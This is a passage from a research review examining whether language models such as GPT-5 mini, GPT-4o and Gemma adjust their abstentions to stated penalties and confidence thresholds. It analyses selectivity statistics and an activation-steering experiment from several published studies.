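This is fairly strong evidence that the models had not simply misunderstood the task. But the longer prompt still asked for a best answer, and it asked for that answer before the confidence. A model that replies in that order without reasoning first has already answered before it states the confidence that is supposed to determine whether it should answer.

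### Payoffs that should settle the matter

Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with much more extreme scores on PopQA's 14,267 questions, many of which are about obscure people and works.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Break-even probability | Questions answered | Error capture (wrong answers withheld) | Retention (right answers given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 0.481 | 0.900 |
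| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 0.474 | 0.906 |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.014 | about 75% | 0.400 | 0.942 |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | None, since abstaining always earns more | about 43% | 0.776 | 0.677 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have led the model to drop every answer with a credence between 0.70 and 0.994, but it withheld slightly fewer of its wrong answers than it had at a penalty of 1. Of the answers it gave at a penalty of 100, 42.5% were wrong. It lost about 29 points per question on average, whereas replying "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.4 points per question.

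Fixed credences could produce this result only if almost none of GPT-5 mini's credences were between 0.70 and 0.994. Its stated confidence suggests otherwise, because under milder payoffs the confidence it reported for the answers it gave was spread over much of the range from 0 to 1.

When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns only 1, even a model that is certain of its answer should abstain. GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions, which miscalibration can't explain, and it earned roughly 23 of the 40 points available per question. The 40-point reward did have some effect, because the share of questions answered fell from 69% to 43% and the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

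Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining matters far more than the penalty for a mistake. But at ordinary values, the size of the reward also made little difference. With a penalty of 1 and no reward mentioned, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the questions. A reward of 0.2 reduced this to 69%. Raising the reward to 0.8 reduced it only to 65%, even though the break-even probability rose from 0.6 to 0.9. Moon interprets these results to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much.

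Even the last drop of 4 percentage points may be incidental. Multiplying all the scores by 10, which should change nothing, lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by about as much, from 69% to 64%. GPT-4o mini's coverage varied even less, staying between 61% and 65% over eight combinations of reward and penalty with break-even probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9.

Two features of the experiment could have weakened the model's response to the penalty. Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with its reasoning set to the minimum, which gave it little opportunity to work out an expected score. Their prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. A model that took this literally would answer whenever it thought it knew, regardless of the points.

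### The same payoffs in a gamble

Earlier models had similar trouble, and the best clue to its cause comes from an experiment on models from 2024. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro four-option questions from GPQA under six pairs of scores for right and wrong answers, with 0 points for refusing. They also used the same scores in a gamble with no factual question. One of four identical boxes contained a prize, and the model could open a box or decline. The table shows how often the models refused.

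| Points for right / wrong | Break-even probability | GPT-4o, questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, questions | All three, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

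In the top row, which is the most revealing, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so answering can at best break even, and only for a model that is certain. Yet on the science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. In the gamble, they refused 93% to 99% of the time, and they opened a box almost every time once the payoffs favoured it. A blind pick wins one time in four, so they were right to switch between the third and fourth rows.

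Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more questions as the penalty grew, going from 16% to 22% and then 42%. That is the right direction, but the model got only about half of these questions right, so it should have refused far more often unless it could tell very well which ones it would get right.

A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examines the reasoning that the models wrote out. In a sample of 100 responses to questions, 4 calculated an expected score, all correctly. In a sample of 100 responses to gambles, 95 calculated one. In one of the question responses without a calculation, the model put its confidence at 95%, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one. It declined to answer, reasoning that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. Answering would have gained 0.55 points on average, so the model seems to have reacted to the large penalty instead of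 calculating. Written reasoning can leave out what determined a reply, but the difference between 4 and 95 is large enough to take seriously.

Wu and colleagues next split the task into three separate prompts. The model answered the question, then stated its confidence, and finally saw the scores and decided whether to submit the answer. At a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Putting all three steps into a single prompt raised the average only to −3.43. The extra instruction that Wang and colleagues tried had also failed.

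With separate prompts, GPT-4o responded sharply to the size of the penalty. It scored −1.12 at a penalty of 4 but −0.05 at a penalty of 8, so it must have answered far fewer questions at the higher penalty. One possible reason is that many of its stated confidences were around 85%, which is above the break-even probability for a penalty of 4 and below the one for a penalty of 8. A score of −0.05 is still no better than refusing every question, so the separate prompts made GPT-4o responsive to the penalty without making its confidence accurate.

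### When the prompt supplies the probability

Unlike an ordinary question, the gamble tells the model its chance of winning and doesn't require it to answer anything. Moon supplied the probability but kept the question, showing each of the twelve versions of small open models its own forced answers to 50 questions. The prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, from 20% to 95%, and gave the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining.

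If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. If it is 95%, the model answers at both. Moon measured how much the tendency to answer fell between the two thresholds in cases where the rule requires a switch to abstaining, and subtracted the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.039.

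A low score can exaggerate the failure, because a model that switches gradually between answering and abstaining around the correct thresholds might score only 0.22. But the models' effective thresholds were also wrong. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the effective thresholds rose by 0.07 to 0.31 in the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 versions and fell in the Tulu 3 versions. OLMo 2 hardly reacted even to the supplied probability, so its effective threshold is not meaningful.

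The probe didn't fully replace the models' own estimates either. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) for the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so they might have applied the rule to a mixture of the two. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the probability in the prompt, so its weak response is better evidence that it didn't apply the threshold.

Moon also removed the question and left only the probability and the rule. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the question was present. These figures are rough because each combination of probability and threshold had only one prompt, but they are consistent with the gamble results in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Including the question seems to interfere with applying the rule, even when the model doesn't have to judge how likely it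 is to be right.

Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on the probe with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. When they had to decide whether to give their own answers with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, even with the "I abstain" line in the prompt. They could compare a printed probability with a threshold, but they made little use of the threshold when they had to provide the probability themselves.

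### Questions answered only at the stricter threshold

Averages can stay flat when responses to individual questions shift in opposite directions, so Moon also checked individual questions for the reversals that fixed credences rule out, using thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Under the standard wording, reversals occurred on an average of 13.5% of the questions, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% depending on the version.

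These results also depend on how abstentions are counted. Under the fixed rule that checks the first sentence for an abstention, OLMo 3 showed reversals on 32% to 54% of the questions, and the other models on at most 2.3%. Moon cautions that these shares are not failure rates, since shifting credences or noise could also produce reversals.

With five thresholds, random noise can also cause a reversal at several points. If a model slipped at random on 3.5% of its decisions, about 13% of the questions it should always answer would show at least one reversal. A small amount of instability could therefore produce the average result. The highest share, 40%, would require a slip on about one decision in eight. Noise at a constant rate can't explain why average abstention fell as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9 under the same wording.

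With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of the questions. A reversal requires an answer, and the models declined nearly every question under that format, so the drop is less impressive than it sounds.

### Why the response is so weak

The models may not register the number, but the gamble is evidence against this, since the same models reversed their decisions when only the scores changed. GPT-5 mini also answered far less often when abstaining earned 40 points. A model might still register the scores when they are the whole problem but miss them when they accompany a long science question. An experimenter could check by asking the model, after it has replied, what the penalty was and how sure it needed to be to answer.

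A better-supported explanation is that models can do the arithmetic but don't combine it with answering a question. This explains why models rarely calculated expected scores in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, why separate prompts helped, and why scores on Moon's probe were higher without the question. Moon's prompts stated the threshold outright and most of the small models still ignored it, so converting points into a threshold can't be the only difficulty. The difficulty isn't universal, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that abstention rose with a stated threshold.

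Wang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models have a deep-seated habit of answering. This fits their finding that models almost never abstained, and it fits how readily the 2024 models answered when they could only lose points. It explains less well why the size of the penalty makes so little difference. GPT-5 mini declined 31% of the PopQA questions, so it had no fixed habit of answering everything, but it declined just as many at a penalty of 1 as at a penalty of 100. In Moon's experiment, the "I abstain" line raised abstention above 90%, but the threshold still had almost no effect.

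Habit may therefore determine how often a model abstains, and that rate may not change with the penalty because the model fails to combine the scores with the question. The leading models of late 2025 responded more to the penalty than the small ones did, but they also differed in size, training and the amount of reasoning they did. Testing them with the gamble, the supplied probabilities and the separate prompts would show whether they are better at combining the scores with the question or just more willing to abstain when a prompt demands more certainty.

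## When models abstain, do they drop the answers least likely to be right?

A model can ignore the size of the penalty and still choose sensibly which answers to withhold. Three studies provide enough data to compare the answers models withheld with the ones they gave.

### Confidence measured in advance

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, measured models' confidence before giving them the option to abstain. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones, which ranged from plausible to absurd. For example, the options for who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

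In the first round, each model had to pick one of the four options by answering with a single digit, so differences in phrasing could not affect the probability it gave to its choice. The researchers recorded these probabilities and rescaled them to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

The second round used the same questions, with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt told the model to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct option (although all of them did), and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Because the prompt mentioned no points or threshold, it was a caution cue, close to the placebo prompt that studies of stated penalties lack.

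GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its confidence in the first round helped predict which ones. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Under the same warning, the confidence at which a model abstained half the time was about 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so these results describe models that respond to such a warning.

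A caution cue therefore does not necessarily make a model hedge indiscriminately. The result also makes a link between confidence and abstention under a stated penalty harder to interpret, because the same link appears when the prompt states no penalty.

### How many of the withheld answers were right?

We can roughly calculate selectivity from the published figures. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it was free to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

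If GPT-4o would have given the same answers in both rounds, it withheld 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. About 60% of the withheld answers were right, compared with 69% of the answers it gave. It withheld 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, so J, the difference between these two rates, is about 0.10. The same calculation for the other models gives similar results:

| Model | Abstained | Right among answers given | Right among answers withheld | J |
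|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 69% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 57% | 50% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 77% | 66% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 71% | 59% | 0.14 |

Sampling error alone gives each J a margin of 0.05 to 0.07 either way, so all four are probably above zero, though Gemma's only just. (The paper prints 60.5% and 73.1% for the accuracy of the answers that Gemma and Qwen gave, which does not match its own counts.)

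The assumption that the answers stayed the same is only partly true. GPT-4o still preferred its original choice among the four options in 82% of cases. Changes between rounds don't distort J if they cancel out, but J is sensitive to any that don't. GPT-4o answered 434 questions when it was free to abstain. If it got 20 more of them right than it had when forced to answer, J would be about 0.02. If it got 20 fewer right, J would be about 0.19.

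For the other three models, the original choice stayed the same less often on the questions they declined (67% to 77% of the time) than on those they answered (78% to 92%). This makes the exact values of J uncertain, but the models were probably only weakly selective.

### Why a strong link with confidence can leave selectivity weak

The link between GPT-4o's confidence and its abstentions is almost certainly not due to chance, but with 1,000 questions, even a moderate link can be detected with that much certainty. Confidence alone scored only 0.11 at predicting whether GPT-4o would abstain, on a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1.

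Selectivity also requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives two quite different sets of AUROC figures. The higher set, reported with the rescaling of the probabilities, includes 0.90 for GPT-4o. The lower set, in the supplement, includes 0.75 for GPT-4o on the 1,000 questions in the experiment.

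| Model | AUROC given with the rescaling | AUROC on the experiment's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The gaps are too large to be sampling error, since each set had 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. The higher figures may be higher because they cover all four options, including absurd ones such as Golden Gate, which a model can easily dismiss. The lower figures are the relevant ones here because they cover the answers that the models later gave or withheld.

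An AUROC of 0.75 and the spread of GPT-4o's confidence suggest that its right answers had roughly 0.15 more confidence on average than its wrong ones. Since abstention falls by 12 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in confidence, GPT-4o would abstain on wrong answers only 15 to 20 points more often than on right ones, even if only this confidence affected its decisions. So a J of 0.10 is on the low side but not surprising.

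GPT-4o could have chosen much better with the same information. If it had given the 434 answers in which its measured confidence was highest, about 82% would have been right instead of 69%, and J would have been about 0.34. The same selection would have given the other three models a J between 0.15 and 0.29. These estimates assume bell-shaped distributions of confidence, but each is at least twice the J that the model achieved.

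The models' own ratings may explain part of the shortfall. In a separate step after the first round, each model saw its answer again and rated it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Yet they helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. If abstention follows a rating that is only weakly related to being right, it will remove right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

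The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study behaved similarly on deceptive questions, where they relied on their confidence as usual even though it was misleading. GPT-4o might also have used its credences consistently. If so, its weak selectivity would reflect poor credences.

The free-abstention results fall only narrowly in the upper row of the two-by-two table of selectivity and response to penalty size, which is the row for models that abstain more often where they would be wrong. They cannot be assigned to a column because the warning contained no number to vary.

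### Instructed thresholds from 0 to 100

The DeepMind researchers did vary the confidence threshold in their last experiment, which used the same 1,000 questions at eleven thresholds from 0% to 100%. They prompted the model to rate silently how likely its answer was to be right, then to answer if the rating was above the threshold and ask an all-knowing "oracle" for advice if it was below.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less as its first-round confidence rose. A one-standard-deviation change in either had a similar effect on the decision, with standardized effects of 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold. Comparing confidence with the threshold would produce this pattern, so GPT-4o belongs in the table's cell for penalty-sensitive selection.

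But GPT-4o often abstained when its confidence was well above the threshold. A model that follows the rule and is 80% confident in an answer should give that answer at any threshold below 80%. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46% when it was 80% confident, and at a threshold of about 10% when it was 60% confident.

Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. No abstention is justified at that threshold, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%. The offer of an oracle's advice may have raised the abstention rate, since help from an oracle sounds more useful than just saying "I don't know".

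The extra abstentions also improved GPT-4o's accuracy very little. Each 10-point rise in the threshold made the answers it gave only about 1 percentage point more accurate. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would noticeably reduce the number of answers but lower the error rate among them by only 4 or 5 points.

The other models were also too cautious when their confidence was 80%. They abstained half the time at thresholds of 54% (Gemma), 67% (Qwen) and 76% (DeepSeek). DeepSeek's 76% is almost correct, but it switched from answering to abstaining very gradually as the threshold rose. Its fitted curve implies that, with 80% confidence, it abstained about 13% of the time at a threshold of 0% and only about 65% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Random sampling may explain part of this gradual change, because the researchers sampled DeepSeek's replies at random but always took the likeliest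 reply from the other models.

A model's place in the table can evidently depend on the wording of the prompt. Gemma barely responded to the threshold under GPT-4o's prompt, but followed it more closely than GPT-4o did once the researchers had reworded the prompt. Confidence still contributed much less to Gemma's decisions than to GPT-4o's. Adding confidence to a statistical model that already included the threshold raised the fit from 0.11 to 0.24 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.34 to 0.37 for Gemma. Gemma was therefore closer than GPT-4o to scaled hedging, in which a higher threshold produces more abstention but hardly improves the choice of which answers to drop.

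These models responded to the threshold, whereas abstention stayed flat in Moon's experiment. The DeepMind prompt told the model exactly what to compare and required only a digit, while Moon's models had to write an answer and work out how to apply the rule. Moon's main models were also much smaller.

### Selectivity under a full scoring rule

Zong and colleagues found much stronger selectivity on PopQA, whose questions have no answer options. The table shows the results for their full prompt, which includes the scoring rule, a request for confidence, and principles. The accuracy of the withheld answers was calculated from the published rates. The last column gives the J obtained by ranking answers by the confidence the model stated under a simpler prompt and keeping the same number of them.

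| Model | Coverage | Right among answers given | Right among answers withheld | J | J when stated confidence selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 65% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 68% | 22% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 49% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The answers the models withheld were clearly less likely to be correct than the ones they gave. At this prompt's break-even probability of 0.70, the models were right on average to decline those questions, and they should have declined more.

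The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with GPT-4o, whose withheld answers were right about 60% of the time. A model with no information about an obscure painter will almost never name the painter's birthplace unaided, but it can often pick the right place from four options when some are absurd.

Careless guesses after an abstention could also make the withheld answers look worse than they were. This effect can't have been large for GPT-5 mini, because its accuracy over all questions, including those guesses, was about 45% under the full prompt and 46% under the plain one.

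Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at matched coverage. Most of that average comes from Llama, whose J was 78% higher than with stated confidence. Gemini's J was 16% higher, and GPT-5 mini's was 8% lower. GPT-5 mini's own decisions about when to abstain therefore separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than ranking by the confidence it stated under another prompt.

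The results also vary a lot between question sets. On TriviaQA, which is easier, the same prompt gave five models J values between 0.07 and 0.18. Those models answered 84% to 98% of the questions, and most abstained too rarely to withhold a large share of their errors.

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, is much harder. GPT-5 mini's J there was 0.11, while ranking by stated confidence gave 0.23. Only 13% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 7% of those it withheld. Llama's J was 0.27, with a margin of error of more than 0.1 because it got only about 60 of the 1,000 questions right in all.

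### What the parts of the prompt contributed

Zong and colleagues removed one part of the full prompt at a time and measured how GPT-5 mini's J changed on PopQA. Coverage changed too, which makes the J values hard to compare. The table therefore also includes d′, the index from exam research that depends less on coverage. The values below are calculated from the published results.

| Prompt | Coverage | J | d′ |
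|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Without the scoring rule | 76% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Only permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 0.35 | 1.1 |

Removing the scoring rule lowered J from 0.44 to 0.33, which Zong and colleagues interpret as a loss of targeting, but it didn't lower d′. GPT-5 mini seems to have separated its right and wrong answers equally well without the rule, and only to have lowered its threshold for answering. The same is true of the principles. A scoring rule is supposed to change the threshold in this way, since stating a penalty gives the model no new information about which of its answers are right.

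The principles changed the other two models' bar for answering and also helped them choose which questions to answer. Adding the principles to a prompt that already had the scoring rule and the request for confidence raised d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2 for Gemini and from 1.0 to 1.3 for Llama. The principles were general advice about honesty, with no number and no information about the questions.

Removing the request for confidence had the largest effect, lowering J from 0.44 to 0.30. At 25% coverage, a d′ of 1.2 would have given a J of about 0.36, so more than half of the fall in J comes from answering fewer questions. The rest of the fall suggests that the model also became somewhat worse at choosing which questions to answer.

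Zong and colleagues conclude that rating its own confidence keeps the model from abstaining too broadly. But the required format puts the confidence rating after the answer, so GPT-5 mini has already answered or declined by the time it writes the rating. The request for a rating might still lead the model to consider its certainty before it answers or declines. It might also make the model more likely to answer, because it can give a doubtful answer a low rating instead of withholding it.

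### The same weak answers go first

The published results also suggest that GPT-5 mini mostly dropped wrong answers when the penalty rose. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining and no principles in the prompt, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowered coverage from 76% to 69%, a drop of about 1,070 answers. Only about a quarter of the dropped answers were right, compared with 58% of the answers it still gave.

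These are net changes, so they don't account for answers that GPT-5 mini gave only at the higher penalty, but the difference in accuracy is large. The break-even probability rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so if the model's credences were calibrated and didn't change with the penalty, 40% to 70% of the dropped answers should have been right. The observed share was lower, which suggests that the model was overconfident or that its threshold for answering was too low at both penalties.

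GPT-5 mini seems to drop weak answers first whenever something makes it abstain more, whether or not it has a reason to. Multiplying all the scores by ten, which should change nothing, removed about 700 more answers, and only about 23% of those were right. So dropping weak answers first is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-5 mini applied its credences to the penalty.

GPT-5 mini's coverage also stayed at 69% when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. In that range, it belongs in the cell for general caution, because it was selective but its threshold for answering did not depend on the size of the penalty. Its coverage did change between penalties of 0 and 1, but by little more than it changed in response to the meaningless change of scale. The results for Gemini and Llama place them in the upper row, but we can't tell which column they belong in because Zong and colleagues did not vary the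 size of the penalty for these two models.

### Good choices that ignore the threshold

General caution is clearest in Moon's results with the "I abstain" line. His twelve versions of small models answered only 7% to 9% of the 500 questions at every threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage | Right among answers given | Points per question on the penalty scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 0.05 |
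| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.05 |

When forced to answer everything, the same models were right about 47% of the time on average, so when allowed to abstain they had kept some of their best answers. But the answers they gave were no more accurate at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5, although a higher threshold should make them more accurate. The models withheld many answers worth giving at 0.5 and gave answers that were not accurate enough at 0.9.

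These averages imply a J of only 0.10 to 0.13, because the models withheld well over 80% of their right answers. Even a perfect selection of so few answers would have had a J between about 0.15 and 0.19. GPT-4o selected much less well in the DeepMind experiment, where its J was also 0.10 but a perfect selection of 434 answers would have had a J of 0.68.

Moon also tested whether selecting answers by P(True) would have improved accuracy at matched coverage. The answers selected this way were 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the ones the models gave, but all three intervals included zero. Each version gave only about 40 answers at each threshold, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

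Models abstained less under the plain rule, which omits the "I abstain" line, so there are more answers to compare. The average selection regret of 0.068 relative to P(True), mentioned earlier, comes from this rule and has an interval from 0.012 to 0.122. This result didn't meet the stricter standard for a clear effect that Moon had set before grading the replies.

The average also hides large differences between versions. Regret was 0.188 for one version and −0.290 for another, which means the second chose much better than P(True). As described earlier, regret also varied with the grader and with the treatment of answers that changed between prompts.

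The same problem affected Moon's comparison with P(IK), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked, before answering, whether it knows the answer. Under the main grader, the models chose slightly better than P(IK), with a regret of −0.059. In both of his checks for changed answers, the regret was positive, meaning the models chose worse than P(IK). In the four versions he could compare under both graders, the regret rose from 0.002 under the main grader to 0.172 under the fixed rule.

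Stated confidence was no steadier as a predictor of whether the models answered. They answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This is a weak relationship, since a model following the threshold would always answer above it and always abstain below it. Under the fixed rule, the models answered 3 points less often when their confidence was above the threshold. Many of the stated figures were close to 100%, so there was little variation to compare with the models' decisions.

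The human-checked labels support the main grader over the fixed rule. A third grader, another language model, agreed with the main one on 97.5% of abstentions in a sample of about 3,300 replies. Moon did not run the third grader on all the replies, so it is unclear whether it would have produced the same regrets.

Selection regret is not enough to tell which row of the table the plain-rule results belong in, because a model may do worse than P(True) at choosing which answers to drop and still do better than chance. The results don't fit either column exactly, since abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose.

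## Is the model consulting confidence in its own answer or something else?

If a model declines questions because they look hard, the answers it withholds could be mostly wrong even though it has not assessed any of them. To rule this out, an experimenter can test whether the model's confidence predicts abstention better than features of the question do, or change its confidence directly and see whether it abstains more or less often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports both experiments.

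### Confidence against its rivals

The researchers compared four predictors of which questions GPT-4o would decline when the prompt urged caution but stated no threshold. The last column gives each predictor's fit when used alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | How the researchers measured it | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rescaled probability of GPT-4o's chosen option when it had to answer | 0.106 |
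| Difficulty | Share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options reshuffled, that got the question right | 0.019 |
| Retrievability | Similarity between the question and the opening text of Wikipedia articles found by searching for it | 0.005 |
| Wording | Ten numbers summarizing the question's topic and phrasing | 0.017 |

With all the predictors in one statistical model, a typical difference in confidence had about ten times the effect of a typical difference in difficulty or retrievability. The researchers report the same ratio for the strongest of the ten numbers describing wording, but the published test statistic for that number implies an effect about a quarter to a third as large as confidence's.

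The comparison is limited by its measures of the rival explanations, none of which captures how hard a question looks. The difficulty score records how often GPT-4o was right, so a question about an obscure village counts as easy if GPT-4o usually answers it correctly. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which all received a score of 0. The ten numbers used to represent wording capture only 23% of the variation in the full representation of the questions, so the comparison leaves out most differences in wording.

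Measuring an explanation poorly makes it look weak, as happened with confidence in the same study. For Qwen 80B, the three rival explanations together had a fit of 0.055. Adding the raw probability of the model's answer left the fit at 0.055, so a researcher who used only that measure would have concluded that confidence contributed nothing. Adding the rescaled probability instead raised the fit to 0.121.

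The difficulty scores for the other three models also came from GPT-4o. They may be a poor measure of difficulty for those models, since their correlation with scores from Gemma 3 27B's own repeated runs was only 0.44. Difficulty still helped to predict Gemma's abstentions after controlling for confidence, and its effect was nearly half that of confidence. Confidence's tenfold advantage over difficulty therefore doesn't hold for every model. Using GPT-4o's scores probably didn't hide a much larger effect of difficulty, because Gemma's own scores had a slightly smaller effect in a later analysis.

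### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

Even a perfect set of predictors could show only that confidence and abstention go together. To test for a causal link, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model is running. The researchers built and used their direction as follows:

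1. They gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it replied.
2. For each question that Gemma answered correctly, they took the probability of its best answer and subtracted the probability of the abstain option.
3. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with a large gap and for 25 with a small gap. The difference between the averages was the "high-confidence" direction, and its reverse was the "low-confidence" direction.
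4. They added one direction or the other, at several strengths, while Gemma faced 500 different questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. At full strength, the low-confidence direction raised this to 66.5%, and the high-confidence direction lowered it to 7.0%.

Gemma's answers were right 59% of the time at the low-confidence extreme and 54% at the high-confidence extreme. If steering didn't change the answers, those Gemma gave only at the high-confidence extreme were right about 51% of the time. Steering toward low confidence greatly reduced how many questions Gemma answered, but the answers it removed were only slightly less accurate than those that remained.

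The researchers next used mediation analysis to estimate how steering had produced its effect. They attributed 67% of the effect to shifted confidence, meaning that probability moved from the abstain option to the answers. They attributed another 26% to a changed decision rule, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

### Confidence or willingness to answer?

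The direction could encode confidence in an answer, unwillingness to abstain, or a mixture of the two, because the gap in the second step depends on the probabilities of both the best answer and the abstain option. In the large-gap group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and the abstain option 0.12. In the small-gap group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27.

The mediation analysis doesn't settle whether the model consults confidence in its own answer. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained when the abstain option had a higher probability than any answer. The analysis measures shifted confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. That is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain, so any direction that made Gemma abstain less would probably appear to work by shifting confidence.

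Suppose the abstain option has a probability of 0.40 and the best answer 0.30, with the other three answers sharing the remaining 0.30. Steering then reduces Gemma's tendency to abstain and changes nothing else. The abstain option falls to 0.20 and the four answers grow in proportion, so the best one rises to 0.40 and Gemma now answers. The analysis would record a shift of 0.30 in confidence, although the best answer has half of the four answers' combined probability both before and after steering.

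Comparing the four answers only with one another would reveal such a case. The researchers made that comparison to check whether Gemma's preferences were stable between rounds, but they didn't use it in their mediation analysis.

They offer some defence of the method. They built the direction from prompts with an abstain option because researchers normally derive a direction in the setting where they will use it. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction doesn't simply contrast right answers with wrong ones, or answering with abstaining. The share attributed to confidence also stayed at about 70% after controlling for difficulty, whether GPT-4o or Gemma rated the difficulty. This makes it less likely that the direction encodes correctness or how hard a question looks, but it could still encode willingness to answer, since Gemma had come close to abstaining on the small-gap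 questions.

Stated confidence provides better support. The models' ratings of their own answers still helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for difficulty, retrievability, wording and token probability. The models gave these ratings in a prompt without an abstain option, so a preference for that option can't have produced them. But the ratings predicted correctness poorly, so they may reflect a general impression of the question more than an assessment of the answer.

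Gemma's activations are evidence against that reading. Activations just before the model answered predicted both its stated confidence and its token probability fairly well, but those at the end of the question, before it had read the options, predicted neither. Both measures therefore seem to depend on the options as well as the question.

Among the same activations, those from just before the forced answer predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures. These activations had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for activations from the end of the question. An estimate of correctness from the activations added nothing to the prediction, so the extra information wasn't hidden knowledge of which answers were right. The researchers leave open what the extra information is.

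### Recognizing a name

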